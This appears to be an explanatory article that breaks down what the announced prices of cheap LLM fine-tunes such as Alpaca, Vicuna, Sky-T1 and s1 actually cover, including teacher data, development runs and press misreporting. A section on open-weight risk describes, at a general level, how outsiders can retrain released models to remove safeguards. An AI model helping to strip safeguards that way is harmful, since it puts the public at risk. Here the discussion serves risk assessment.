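# What low-cost AI fine-tunes really cost: Alpaca, Vicuna, Sky-T1, s1 and the expenses their headline figures leave out

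## What goes into the cost of a fine-tune

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which few organisations can afford. Some developers of these systems publish the weights, so anyone can download them and continue the training. Models released this way are called open-weight models.

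Fine-tuning means further training an existing model, called the base model, on a comparatively small dataset. Since 2023, small teams have announced fine-tunes at very low costs: under $600 for Alpaca, about $300 for Vicuna, under $450 for Sky-T1 and under $50 for s1. These are headline figures, the dollar amounts the fine-tunes became known for. Most of them cover one successful training run and leave out much of the work before it.

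### Teacher models and training records

A fine-tune needs examples of the behaviour its makers want. People write these slowly, so low-cost projects usually take them from a stronger model, called the teacher. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues started with 175 human-written examples and prompted their teacher, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, for more until they had 52,000. They then used these to fine-tune their base model, Meta's LLaMA 7B, which has 7 billion weights. For *Vicuna* (2023), university researchers at LMSYS collected about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on a sharing website, so they didn't have to buy teacher output.

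An Alpaca training record has three fields, which PyTorch's *alpaca_dataset* documentation lists as instruction, input and output. For example, a record might have the instruction "Work out the total price", the input "three notebooks at $4 each and one pen at $2", and the output "$14". Training runs the record through the model and shifts the weights slightly to make "$14" a more probable continuation of the text before it, then repeats the process with the next record.

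A reasoning trace is the written working that a model produces before its answer. With a trace, the same record would also contain a line such as "Three notebooks cost 3 × $4 = $12, and the pen makes it $14." In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 1,000 such records, each with a question, a trace and a solution. They took the traces from one of Google's Gemini models. Real traces run much longer than one line. In one example, the finished s1 model counts the r's in "raspberry" letter by letter, arrives at two, returns to the question and ends at three. Longer traces cost more because providers charge for a teacher's output by the token, meaning a word or piece of a word.

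### The price of one training run

The final run is the training run that produced the released model. Its cost is a multiplication:

cost of the final run = number of GPUs × hours × price per GPU-hour

Most AI training runs on graphics processors, or GPUs, and a GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour. The s1 run took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 GPUs, or about 7 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $14. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) applied the same multiplication to the largest models of its day.

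The price per hour is often an assumption. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used $2 in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The median 2026 price for the chip was also close to $2 in *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026), a project in which AI agents ran computer experiments in biology. Teams can pay less by renting at spot prices, which are lower because the provider may take the processors back at any time. LMSYS reported that spot rental cut the cost of training the larger Vicuna model from around $1,000 to $300. Teams that own their processors pay no rent. For the largest models, Cottier and colleagues found that estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high, on average, as estimates based on hardware wear and electricity. Muennighoff and colleagues did part of their work on a Stanford University cluster, so any dollar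 price for s1 is at least partly converted from GPU-hours rather than a sum anyone paid.

Researchers also have some choice about which hours to count. In the biology project, the researchers counted the time their jobs used, which is less than the time they held the machines, and left out a warm-up phase whose GPU use nobody had recorded.

### The other lines of the bill

The final run is one line in a longer sum:

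full cost = base model + teacher output + data collection and checking + development runs + final run + evaluation + staff

The fine-tuning team downloads the base model for free, but someone else paid to train it. A comparison table from LMSYS lists 135,000 GPU-hours for the LLaMA model with 13 billion weights and $300 for Vicuna, which was built on it. Because one figure is in hours and the other in dollars, readers can easily miss how large the gap is.

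Teacher output is the price of the examples. Data collection and checking covers finding good questions and removing bad records, which can take several more models. The s1 team gathered 59,029 questions from 16 sources and requested a trace from the teacher for each. After a first round of filtering, they ran two other models on the questions, graded the attempts with a third, and removed any question that either model could already solve. They kept 1,000 records, so a price for 1,000 traces would leave out the cost of nearly all the traces the project generated.

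Development runs are all the other training runs of a project: trials, failures, and comparisons that help the team choose a recipe. An ablation is a run that changes or removes one ingredient to measure its effect. Muennighoff and colleagues, for instance, trained on 1,000 randomly chosen records to test whether their careful selection had helped. Cottier and colleagues estimated that all the computing behind a frontier model, including experiments, failed attempts and evaluation, is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. They based this range on a handful of very large models, and there is no strong reason to expect a fine-tune to stay inside it, since a team can afford to repeat a $14 run a hundred times.

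Evaluation means testing the fine-tuned model. Five student authors compared Alpaca's answers by hand with those of its teacher model, which took time but no money. LMSYS had OpenAI's GPT-4 grade answers to 80 questions, which incurs a usage fee.

Cottier and colleagues estimated that research staff, including their equity, accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the total development cost of four very large models. The share could well be higher for a fine-tune, because computing costs much less but people still have to write the code and read the outputs. AI agents have begun to do some of this work, which moves part of the cost from salaries to model usage. The costs in *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* included $4,040 for GPUs and about $3,340, at list price, for the two DeepSeek models that the agents used.

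### One project at $100 and at $10,000

The following example uses invented round numbers for one team's project. To avoid double counting, the staff line covers all the team's own hours, and the other lines cover only outside purchases.

| Line | What the team did | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Downloaded it | $0 |
| Teacher output | Bought 30,000 examples at 3 cents each | $900 |
| Data collection and checking | Paid a service to screen the examples | $500 |
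| Development runs | Made 30 runs at $50 each | $1,500 |
| Final run | Used 10 GPUs for 5 hours at $2 per GPU-hour | $100 |
| Evaluation | Paid for automated grading | $500 |
| Staff | Worked 130 hours at $50 an hour | $6,500 |
| Total | | $10,000 |

The team could truthfully report that training the model cost $100, that the final run and the teacher output together cost $1,000, or that the whole project cost $10,000. The Alpaca team used the second method. None of these figures includes the cost of the base model.

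The same is true of DeepSeek's accounts for its V3 model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts the cost of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, at $5.328 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. Extending the length of text the model can handle cost another $238,000, and post-training, which includes fine-tuning, cost $10,000. DeepSeek noted that the total of $5.576 million excludes earlier research and ablations. Bengio and colleagues cite the $10,000 as the approximate price of fine-tuning V3 on the outputs of R1, a DeepSeek model built for reasoning. They mistakenly add that the pre-training cost went unreported, though it appears in the same table. The $10,000 is accurate for post-training but doesn't include any of the cost of building R1.

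### Cost to repeat and cost to develop

The cost to repeat is the cost of carrying out a known recipe with whatever data the original team has published. The cost to develop is the cost of finding the recipe and building the data, which in the invented project is $10,000. If the team publishes both its recipe and its data, a newcomer can repeat the work for $100 and a few hours of attention. If the team publishes only the recipe, the newcomer has to buy and screen examples again, which raises the cost to $1,500. That is still far less than the first team spent, because the newcomer skips the thirty development runs and most of the working hours.

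The cost of repeating a fine-tune depends heavily on what the team releases. Taori and colleagues released their recipe and data, and said that reproducing Alpaca would cost under $600. LMSYS released Vicuna's code and weights but had no plan to release its dataset, so an outsider could not repeat the training exactly. An outsider who only wanted the finished model did not need to repeat it, because once a fine-tune's weights are public, the only cost of getting the model is the download.

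The gap between the two costs can be wide in large companies too. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6 percent of research computing budgets at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. They reason that a competitor who learns what works could replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost. This is plausible, but their estimates support it only weakly. If it were generally true, companies that follow the leaders should spend a larger share of their computing budgets on final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai does not, and the estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars. The budgets also include basic research that may have had little to do with any released model, so they overstate what it took to develop one.

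### Why the price matters for open weights

Nobody can recall a model after its weights are released. Bengio and colleagues explain that a hosting site can delete its copy, but people who have already downloaded the model can keep it and pass it on. The developer therefore has to consider later versions of the model as well as the one it releases. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend assessing an open-weight model by the capability that a well-resourced outsider could extract from it through fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists pre-release tests of deliberate retraining for harm among its priorities. Such retraining can also start from a model close to the best available. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the most capable open-weight models have trailed the leading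 closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

The cost of an improvement affects how many people could make it. Tse and colleagues sort the possible actors into four tiers: ordinary users, who do not modify weights; skilled developers, who have a single machine and public fine-tuning tools; professional teams, who can engineer more thorough retraining; and a few actors with resources comparable to a model developer's. A skilled developer could follow a $100 recipe with published data, but probably could not make an improvement that takes months of trial runs and a new dataset. Some of an attacker's expenses would differ from a university team's, but the total would still depend on whether a recipe already exists.

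Two points in the same framework complicate the link between price and risk. A capable team can strip a model of its safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download, so a high development cost protects the public only until someone pays it and shares the model. On the other hand, the largest open-weight models require substantial computing power and expertise just to run, and the price of fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights does not apply to them.

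### What each kind of evidence covers

Hardly any source covers the full cost. A developer's announcement typically prices the final run and sometimes the teacher output. Outsiders can recalculate the cost of teacher output and data from quantities and list prices if the team disclosed how much it generated. They can also estimate the cost of development runs from a paper's experiment tables, but only for the runs the researchers chose to include. For example, the main experiments in the tables of *DeepLoop* (2026), a paper on language-model design, took about 3,700 GPU-hours, and exploratory runs left out of the main paper took about 7,000 more. An estimate based on those tables would have missed about two-thirds of the computing.

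Accounts of whole projects can include failed runs and staff time, as far as the team recorded them. Independent tests of the finished models add no dollar amounts, but they are needed to establish whether a cheap fine-tune matched the more expensive model it was said to match. For harmful fine-tuning, the most direct evidence comes from adversarial experiments, in which researchers retrain a released model to remove its safeguards or add dangerous skills. The GPU bill for these experiments leaves out the researchers' expertise.

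## What the developers announced

The Alpaca, Vicuna, Sky-T1 and s1 teams all published how many GPUs they trained on and for how long. Dividing each reported price by the GPU-hours gives an hourly rate per GPU, which differs considerably among the four models.

### The four final runs

Taori and colleagues trained Alpaca in 24 GPU-hours, using eight Nvidia A100s (the generation before the H100) for 3 hours. In their March 2023 announcement, they wrote that the run "costs less than $100 on most cloud compute providers", which implies a rate of at most $4.17 per GPU-hour. This is a market price, and they did not say what they had paid. The rest of the headline figure is the less than $500 they reported spending on OpenAI's API to generate the training data.

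The announced cost of under $600 overstates what it costs to repeat Alpaca, because anyone who downloads the published training data pays only for the training run, which cost under $100. But the figure excludes the public demo, which the team put online with the model and later took down, partly because of hosting costs.

LMSYS announced Vicuna on 30 March 2023. According to LMSYS, training took one day on eight A100s. That is roughly 192 GPU-hours, eight times as many as Alpaca took. The best-known version of Vicuna has 13 billion weights to Alpaca's 7 billion, the dataset was larger, and the team raised the maximum length of a training passage from 512 tokens to 2,048. The regular price of around $1,000 implies a rate of $5.21 per GPU-hour, and the spot price of $300 implies $1.56. Both rates are approximate because "one day" is a round number. If the run took 20 hours, they would be $6.25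 and $1.88.

The team got the lower price with SkyPilot, a tool that searches cloud providers for cheap machines. When a provider reclaims a machine during a run, SkyPilot recovers the job, moving it to another of the provider's zones if necessary. For the smaller Vicuna model, with 7 billion weights, LMSYS reported a drop from $500 to $140. It gave no training time for this model, but at the same hourly rates these prices correspond to 90 to 96 GPU-hours, about half a day on eight chips.

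In a table comparing several models, LMSYS listed a regular price of $100 for training Alpaca but a spot price of $140 for training the Vicuna model of the same size. Mixing the two kinds of price makes the Vicuna run look only 40 percent more expensive. At regular prices, it would have cost $500.

Spot machines can also be hard to find. A few months later, Vicuna's co-creators adapted their recipe to Llama 2, Meta's next open-weight model, in SkyPilot's *Train Your Own Vicuna on Llama-2*. At the time, only Google Cloud offered spot prices on the eight-GPU machine they used, while at least four providers rented it at the regular price. Someone planning to repeat the run would have been wise to budget $1,000, even though it might cost only $300 at spot prices.

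Sky-T1 followed in January 2025 from NovaSky, a group at the University of California, Berkeley. *Sky-T1* reports training for 19 hours on eight H100s, or 152 GPU-hours. The group priced this at about $450 using the rates of Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs, which implies $2.96 per GPU-hour. H100s have since become cheaper to rent. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) uses $2 as the approximate market rate in December 2025, and at that rate the Sky-T1 run would cost $304.

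NovaSky stated the cost slightly inconsistently, as "~$450" in its description of the training, "less than $450" in its introduction and "within $450" in its title. The difference in money is trivial, but NovaSky had presented an estimate as an upper limit before any journalist wrote about it.

The s1 run was by far the smallest, at 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or 6.9 GPU-hours. In their paper, Muennighoff and colleagues described the run only by these figures and gave no price for the model. The paper's reference list includes a dollar amount, but it is for Sky-T1 and appears in the title of that cited work.

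| Model | Base model | Final run | GPU-hours | Price and its basis | Price per GPU-hour | What the price includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | LLaMA 7B | 8 A100s, 3 hours | 24 | Under $100 at typical cloud prices, plus under $500 for data | Under $4.17 | Final run and teacher output |
| Vicuna-13B | LLaMA 13B | 8 A100s, about a day | 192 | $300 at spot prices, about $1,000 at regular prices | $1.56 or $5.21 | Final run |
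| Sky-T1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 8 H100s, 19 hours | 152 | About $450 at Lambda's list price | $2.96 | Final run |
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 16 H100s, 26 minutes | 6.9 | None in the paper; about $20 to rent, according to Muennighoff | $2.88 | Final run |

Only Alpaca's total includes the cost of data. This makes Alpaca look twice as expensive as Vicuna, at $600 against $300, although its final training run used an eighth of the GPU-hours. The headline figures for the 2025 models, Sky-T1 and s1, are also a poor guide to GPU-hours. Both teams started from the same open-weight model, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained on H100s. The Sky-T1 run took 22 times as many GPU-hours as the s1 run, but its headline figure is only nine times as high, at $450 against $50.

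GPU-hours are a better basis for comparison than dollars, at least between runs on the same chip, but they don't show how many GPUs a run needs at once. Clark (2025), in the AI newsletter *Import AI 399*, described s1 as taking about 7 hours of training on an H100. The total is right, but the training would not have fitted on a single chip. At two bytes per weight, the model alone fills 64 of an H100's 80 gigabytes, and training needs several times that much in addition. Muennighoff and colleagues used software that splits the model across many GPUs. NovaSky used similar software that also moves part of the load into the computer's ordinary memory. Repeating either run as published takes a group of connected, high-end GPUs, though only for a short time.

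### Three prices for one run

The s1 paper came out on 31 January 2025. Within a week, three different prices for its final training run were circulating, none of them from the paper.

The lowest figure came from Tim Kellogg, an AI blogger. He noted on Bluesky that training had taken 26 minutes on 16 H100s and guessed at the cost: "so what, ~$6?" On 3 February he put the guess in the title of a longer article, *S1: The $6 R1 Competitor?* (2025), where he wrote that each training run "equates to around $6". The title refers to DeepSeek's R1, which had caused a stir the month before. The programmer Simon Willison then recommended the article on his own blog and described s1 as fine-tuned "for just $6", without saying that the number was a guess.

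The guess was probably too low by a factor of two or three. A price of $6 implies 87 cents per GPU-hour, which is less than half the market rate at the end of 2025 and little more than half the spot price LMSYS reported for older chips. Kellogg did not say what rate he used.

Muennighoff gave the $20 figure in an interview with the news site TechCrunch. According to BGR, he said he could rent the necessary computing at the time for about that much. This works out at $2.88 per GPU-hour, very close to the Lambda rate NovaSky used a few weeks earlier. It is the most believable of the three prices and the only one that comes from a member of the team.

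The third price, "under $50", is the one that caught on. It seems to have spread from TechCrunch, which Windows Central credited for it. Other outlets made its source sound more authoritative. Silicon UK's *Researchers Deliver High-Performance AI Model For Under $50* attributes the figure to the researchers. TweakTown's *US researchers built a DeepSeek competitor* mentions a budget of less than $50 in the same sentence as the research paper, so a reader would assume that the figure comes from the paper. In March, Muennighoff discussed the work on TWIML AI's *Inside s1* (2025), a podcast episode whose full title gives the figure as the cost to train.

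$50 is a safe upper limit for the cost of the final run. The GPUs would have had to cost more than $7.21 an hour each to exceed that, and none of the rates in the table is close to $7.21. The limit is also loose, since the run would cost about $14 at $2 per GPU-hour.

### From training the model to building it

The developers mostly described their figures accurately. LMSYS wrote of "the cost of training" Vicuna, and NovaSky wrote that they had trained Sky-T1 for less than $450. Taori and colleagues wrote about the cost of reproducing Alpaca, and NovaSky used the phrase "train your own" in its title. Muennighoff told TechCrunch what the computing would cost to rent now. These statements are about the cost to repeat the work, which doesn't depend on the number of earlier attempts.

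Many journalists turned the developers' figures into statements about what the team had spent to create the model. Muennighoff's $20 is the clearest example. BGR described it as the price of renting computing, but SiliconANGLE reported in *New LLM developed for under $50 outperforms OpenAI's o1-preview* (2025) that s1 had cost about $20 worth of hardware to develop. Development also includes data collection, trials and staff, which the $20 does not cover. The $20 would pay for 26 minutes of using the 16 H100 chips, but buying them would have cost around $400,000, since each sold for roughly $25,000 at the time.

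Other outlets made the same change in fewer words. Digital Trends' *Turns out, it's not that hard to do what OpenAI does* reported that s1 had cost "just $50 in cloud compute credits to build", which also turned an upper limit into an exact price. TweakTown's headline claimed that researchers had built a competitor to DeepSeek for less than the price of a tank of gas. Windows Central went furthest, claiming in its headline that researchers had developed a $50 competitor to OpenAI in less than 30 minutes. The half hour covers only the final training run and leaves out the work of collecting and filtering the training data.

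Some coverage was more careful. Gizmodo specified in the full headline of *New AI Reasoning Model Rivaling OpenAI Trained on Less Than $50* that the money was for compute, and warned in the article that s1 did not show that anyone could train a model from scratch for $50. Clark gave the GPU time instead of a price, and pointed out that the method depends on an existing powerful model to generate the reasoning. In July 2025, Quanta Magazine wrote that Sky-T1 cost less than $450 to train and attributed the figure to the lab.

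The developers share some of the responsibility, though. NovaSky wrote that training Sky-T1 for less than $450 demonstrated that high-level reasoning could be replicated "affordably and efficiently". The price of one run can't by itself support a claim about what it takes to reach a capability. On the model's download page, as copied in DeepInfra's *Sky-T1-32B-Preview*, they cited their own post under another title, in which they claimed the performance of OpenAI's o1-preview "in $450 budget". A budget normally covers a whole project. The guide to retraining Vicuna contains a smaller slip of the same kind. It gives a cost of about $300, which is the spot price LMSYS had reported for the 13-billion-weight model, but the default command trains the 7-billion-weight model, for which they had reported $140.

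### Donated computing

NovaSky thanked Lambda and Anyscale, another computing company, for "amazing compute support", so Lambda was both a sponsor and the source of the price list. NovaSky did not specify how many GPU-hours the companies donated or which runs used them. The $450 may well be the list price of computing the team received for free.

For s1, Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged Stanford University's financial support for Marlowe, the cluster on which they did part of the work, but did not say whether that part included the final training run. The 2023 teams mentioned less. For Vicuna, LMSYS thanked a colleague at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, for support with the machines that served the public demo, which is separate from training. For Alpaca, Taori and colleagues thanked two Stanford bodies in general terms for their support.

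The rental price is still the right figure for a final run, because a stranger who wants to repeat Sky-T1 has to rent GPUs. Donated computing matters more for the development runs. A team with free processors can try one version after another without receiving a bill, so it has little reason to keep count. Someone without a sponsor pays for every failed attempt. The announced figures are a poor guide to the computing that person would need to make a harmful change for which no recipe exists, and the difference is likely to be larger where a sponsor or a university covered the cost of experimenting.

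### What an outsider can check

The GPU-hours are the most reliable figures in these announcements because others can check them. NovaSky released its data, code, weights and training log. Muennighoff and colleagues also released their data, code and weights. Anyone with a few hundred dollars can repeat the training, time it and multiply by the current GPU price. If the s1 run had taken 26 hours instead of 26 minutes, people would have found out quickly.

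Repeating Vicuna's training with the guide can take little work. The user applies to Meta for access to Llama 2, which may take a day or two, then downloads the recipe and starts the training with a single command. The recipe fetches a file of conversations from the sharing website that LMSYS had used, so the user doesn't have to collect any. The cost of repeating the training is then very nearly the price of the GPUs. The same would be true for someone with bad intentions if a suitable recipe and dataset were already public.

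Repeating a training run doesn't show how many runs came before it. The s1 training takes 26 minutes however many attempts the team needed to find its settings. NovaSky mentioned earlier trials with smaller models and different mixtures of data but priced only the run that produced the released model. Kellogg's low estimate of $6 was for each run, and he noted that the s1 team had made many of them.

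Some later papers are more explicit about what their prices cover. *Tina* (2025), which describes a small reasoning model, gives a cost of $9 in its abstract. An appendix explains that this is the estimated cost of training up to the best checkpoint (the saved copy of the model that performed best) and evaluating only that copy. A complete pass through the training data costs $14, without evaluation. A team can't know which checkpoint is best until it has trained past it and tested the alternatives, so finding it costs more than $9. The paper's comparison with other models also leaves out evaluation costs, because several of the other teams had not reported them.

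*Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) goes further, giving three costs for adapting open-weight models to extract information from radiology reports. The fine-tune the researchers recommend took 1.65 GPU-hours and cost $1.17, at a rate of about 71 cents per GPU-hour that spreads the chip's purchase price over its working life. Adding the labels they bought from OpenAI's GPT-4o for 2,000 reports brings the total to about $6.05. All 20 experimental runs took 95 GPU-hours and cost $67.32, or 57 times as much as the single fine-tune. A hospital repeating the work would need $6.05, or $1.17 if it already had the labels, while a team that had to find out which method worked best would need something closer to $67.32.

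It can be reasonable to leave out a cost if the reader is told about it. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* describes training more than 40,000 small modifications of language models, many for a cent or two each. The paper states that these prices exclude the training data, which for one task was about 200 million tokens from an OpenAI model and cost around $120. The researchers excluded it because they could reuse the data for different models and so had to pay for it only once. That is fair for a team that already has the data, but anyone without it would first have to spend the $120.

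## Teacher models and data: costs recalculated from quantities and prices

Of the four teams, only Taori and colleagues put a price on their training data. An outsider can estimate the cost of the other three datasets with a second multiplication:

cost of teacher output = number of examples × tokens per example × price per token

The number of examples should include those the team generated and then threw away. Teams usually publish how many examples they kept, sometimes how many they generated, and rarely how long the examples were, so any estimate combines published numbers with assumptions. The token prices assumed in the table are close to what OpenAI charged when the teams did the work.

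| Project | Examples | Tokens per example | Price | Cost of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 52,000 kept (published) | About 480 (inferred from the cost) | $20 per million tokens (assumed) | Under $500 (published) |
| Vicuna | About 70,000 conversations collected (published) | 2,048 (assumed) | $2 per million tokens (assumed) | Nothing for the conversations; $290 to $2,000 to generate them (estimated) |
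| Sky-T1 | 17,000 kept (published); about 45,000 generated (inferred) | 3,600 (borrowed from s1) | GPU rental plus GPT-4o-mini fees (assumed) | $180 to $250 (estimated) |
| s1 | 59,029 generated; 1,000 kept (published) | 3,600 of reasoning (published); 600 of answer (assumed) | Teacher free at the time (published) | About $700, or $800 to $1,600 with a paid teacher (estimated) |

### Alpaca and Vicuna

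Data accounts for five sixths of Alpaca's headline figure. The 52,000 examples cost under $500, or just under one cent each. At $20 per million tokens, $500 would have bought 25 million tokens, or about 480 per example. These had to cover both the answers and the prompts, which included some human-written examples to guide the teacher. Taori and colleagues adapted the published self-instruct method and reported that simplifying it had cut the cost significantly. The $500 covers running the simplified version but excludes the cost of developing it.

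Teacher output has become cheaper. As of late 2026, Google charges $3.75 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a far stronger model than Alpaca's teacher. At that rate, 25 million tokens would cost $94, or half that for requests that don't need an immediate response.

Vicuna's headline figure includes nothing for data, because LMSYS got its conversations for free from a public website. The figure is therefore little help in estimating what a similar dataset would cost a newcomer without such a source.

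If the average conversation filled one training passage of 2,048 tokens, the 70,000 conversations would contain about 143 million tokens and would have cost about $290 to generate at $2 per million. The real bill would have been higher, because an API charges for the earlier part of a conversation again each time the user adds a message. If each conversation had four exchanges of equal length, the number of billed tokens would be two and a half times as high, and the cost would be about $720.

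The lower estimates of Vicuna's data cost are more believable than the one implied by its announcement, in which LMSYS described the dataset as 40 times larger than Alpaca's. The dataset had only about a third more examples, so LMSYS was presumably comparing the amount of text. Alpaca's data cost $500, so 40 times as much text would cost $20,000, or $2,000 at a tenth of the price per token. But the smaller Vicuna model took only about four times as many GPU-hours to train as Alpaca, which is hard to reconcile with 40 times as much text unless the training was far more efficient. Adding even the lowest estimate would roughly double Vicuna's headline figure of $300.

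None of these estimates covers the users' side of the conversations. People typed those questions because they wanted answers, and questions like that can't be bought through an API. A team without them could have a model generate questions, as the Alpaca team did, but those would probably be less varied.

### Sky-T1 and Bespoke-Stratos

The $450 figure for Sky-T1 excludes all the data work. NovaSky took maths and coding problems from existing collections and had QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, write traces for them. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, then rewrote the traces in a standard format. NovaSky kept only the traces whose maths answers exactly matched the known answer or whose code passed the tests supplied with the problem.

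The rewriting helped automatic checks find QwQ's finished programs, which were sometimes in the middle of a trace. On one collection of coding problems, NovaSky measured an accuracy of about 25 percent when it treated the last block of code as the answer, and over 90 percent after rewriting. The team must therefore have rewritten at least some traces before deciding which to keep, so GPT-4o-mini probably processed more than the final 17,000.

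NovaSky did not publish how many traces it generated, but a later project gives some indication. In January 2025 Bespoke Labs, a start-up that makes tools for building datasets, reran the Sky-T1 data pipeline with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher. The company's *Bespoke-Stratos* reports that NovaSky's maths checker often discarded correct solutions because it failed to find the answer in them. When Bespoke Labs used GPT-4o-mini as the checker instead, the share of solutions it could keep rose from 25 to 73 percent.

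If NovaSky also kept 25 percent of its traces, its 10,000 maths examples required about 40,000 traces. Adding the 5,000 coding examples brings the total to at least 45,000. About 1,000 more examples, on science and puzzles, came from another project. At 3,600 tokens each, 45,000 traces contain 162 million tokens. An H100 that serves many requests at once might produce 1,000 tokens per second from a model of this size. At that speed, the job would take about 45 GPU-hours and cost $133 at the rate NovaSky used for its final run. GPT-4o-mini's fees would add $45 to $120, depending on how many traces it rewrote, assuming prices of 15 cents per million tokens read and 60 cents per million written.

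This would add roughly 50% to the headline figure. The estimate could easily be too low, because it uses the trace length from a different teacher model, and the cost is proportional to trace length.

Bespoke Labs' own spending is more certain. The company reported that generating its dataset with DeepSeek-R1 took an hour and a half and cost $800. According to *Bespoke-Stratos-32B*, training took 27 hours on eight H100s, or 216 GPU-hours. That would cost $639 at the Lambda rate used to calculate Sky-T1's $450, or $432 at $2 per GPU-hour, both less than the cost of the data.

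The $800 is well above the estimate for Sky-T1, mostly because R1 is a much larger model than QwQ and costs more to run. R1 may also write longer traces, which would explain why the training took 42 percent more GPU-hours than Sky-T1's, although both projects started from the same base model and had about 17,000 examples. But the company did not need to rewrite R1's traces, and its better checker saved money, since at the 25 percent rate it would have had to buy almost three times as many maths traces to get the same number of usable ones.

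The more expensive teacher seems to have been worth it. In the company's tests, the new model solved 19 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, while Sky-T1 solved 13. Thirty problems is a small test, but the new model also scored higher on every other benchmark the company listed.

Bespoke Labs spent its $800 applying a recipe that NovaSky had already developed. It took the question collections, the proportions of maths and code, and the training settings from Sky-T1. The $800 therefore covers repeating the data pipeline with a new teacher model. NovaSky's cost to develop the pipeline is unknown.

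### The s1 pipeline

Muennighoff and colleagues sent all 59,029 of s1's questions to Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental, an early Google reasoning model. They measured its reasoning traces at 3,600 tokens on average, or about 212 million tokens in total. If each answer added another 600 tokens, the teacher model generated about 248 million.

The teacher model was almost certainly free to use. OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, lists it at $0 for both input and output on its page *Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental* (2024). A reply in the Google developer forum thread *Clarification on Gemini 2.0 Pro API Pricing and Rate Limits* explains that Google offered its experimental models only for free, in exchange for feedback.

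Google limited the number of requests instead. A reply in the forum thread *Has the RPM (requests per minute) for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental 01-21 been adjusted?* gives limits of 10 requests per minute and fewer than 1,500 per day for a slightly later version of the model. At 1,500 per day, one account would have needed 39 days to send all the questions. The s1 paper came out 43 days after the model, so the team presumably used several accounts or had a higher limit.

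The prices of similar models give an estimate of what the free output was worth. Google's *Pricing models*, from February 2025, lists the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash at 40 cents per million output tokens, which would make the traces worth about $100. Later that year, Google charged $3.50 per million output tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with reasoning switched on. At that price, the traces would have cost about $870. Gemini 2.5 Flash is more like the model that produced the traces, since it also writes out its reasoning, but it is newer.

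After collecting the traces, the team dropped questions for which the API had returned an error, leaving 54,116, and then those with formatting problems such as references to missing images, leaving 51,581. It then tested two Qwen models, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, on the questions and removed every one that either model could solve, leaving 24,496. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, graded the attempts against reference solutions.

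Claude also sorted questions by field, such as geometry or quantum theory. The team then repeatedly picked a field at random and drew a question from it, favouring questions with long traces, until it had 1,000. The finished set contains 4.7 million tokens, an average of 4,700 per example.

The next table shows the cost of each step. The 2025 column assumes that Claude cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. The 2026 column uses Gemini 3.8 Flash as both teacher and grader. The GPU rates are $2.88 and $2 per hour, respectively.

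| Step | Published quantity | Assumptions | Early 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini writes traces and answers | 59,029 questions, 3,600 tokens of reasoning each | 200 tokens read and 600 per answer | $0 | $940 |
| Two Qwen models attempt the questions | 51,581 questions | 700 tokens per attempt, 12.5 GPU-hours in all | $35 | $25 |
| Claude grades the attempts | Two attempts per question, 103,162 in all | 1,300 tokens read and 150 written per attempt | $630 | $160 |
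| Claude sorts the questions by field | 24,496 questions | 500 tokens read and 10 written per question | $40 | $10 |
| Total | | | $705 | $1,135 |

On these assumptions, the data for s1 cost about 35 times as much as the $20 that Muennighoff quoted for the final run. Most of that was for grading, which needed over 100,000 requests to a fairly expensive commercial model. Press coverage of the $50 figure rarely mentioned the grading. The estimate depends on the length of the attempts and reference solutions, which the team did not report, so the true cost could easily be half or twice as much. Even half would be many times the cost of the final run. Running the Qwen models probably also took more GPU time than the final run's 6.9 GPU-hours.

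The total for late 2026 is higher because the buyer pays for the teacher model, even though grading has become much cheaper. Google's half-price rate for requests that can wait would reduce the total to about $580, but the list prices for Gemini 3.8 Flash are due to double on 1 January 2027. Google still has a free tier, so someone willing to wait might again pay nothing for the traces. However, its terms allow Google to use what free users submit to improve its products, a drawback for anyone who wants to keep their questions private.

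The 2026 total probably overstates what a careful buyer would spend. The s1 team generated traces for all its questions before checking which were hard enough to keep, and it had no reason to do otherwise because its teacher model was free. A team paying by the token could run the Qwen models first and buy traces for only the 24,496 questions that neither could solve, which would reduce the teacher-model cost from $940 to about $390.

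By contrast, Bespoke-Stratos spent $800 on about 17,000 usable traces from DeepSeek-R1, or just under 5 cents each. Counting the discarded traces too, and assuming that 73 percent passed, the cost was about 3.5 cents per trace. At those rates, traces for 59,029 questions would cost between $2,000 and $2,800.

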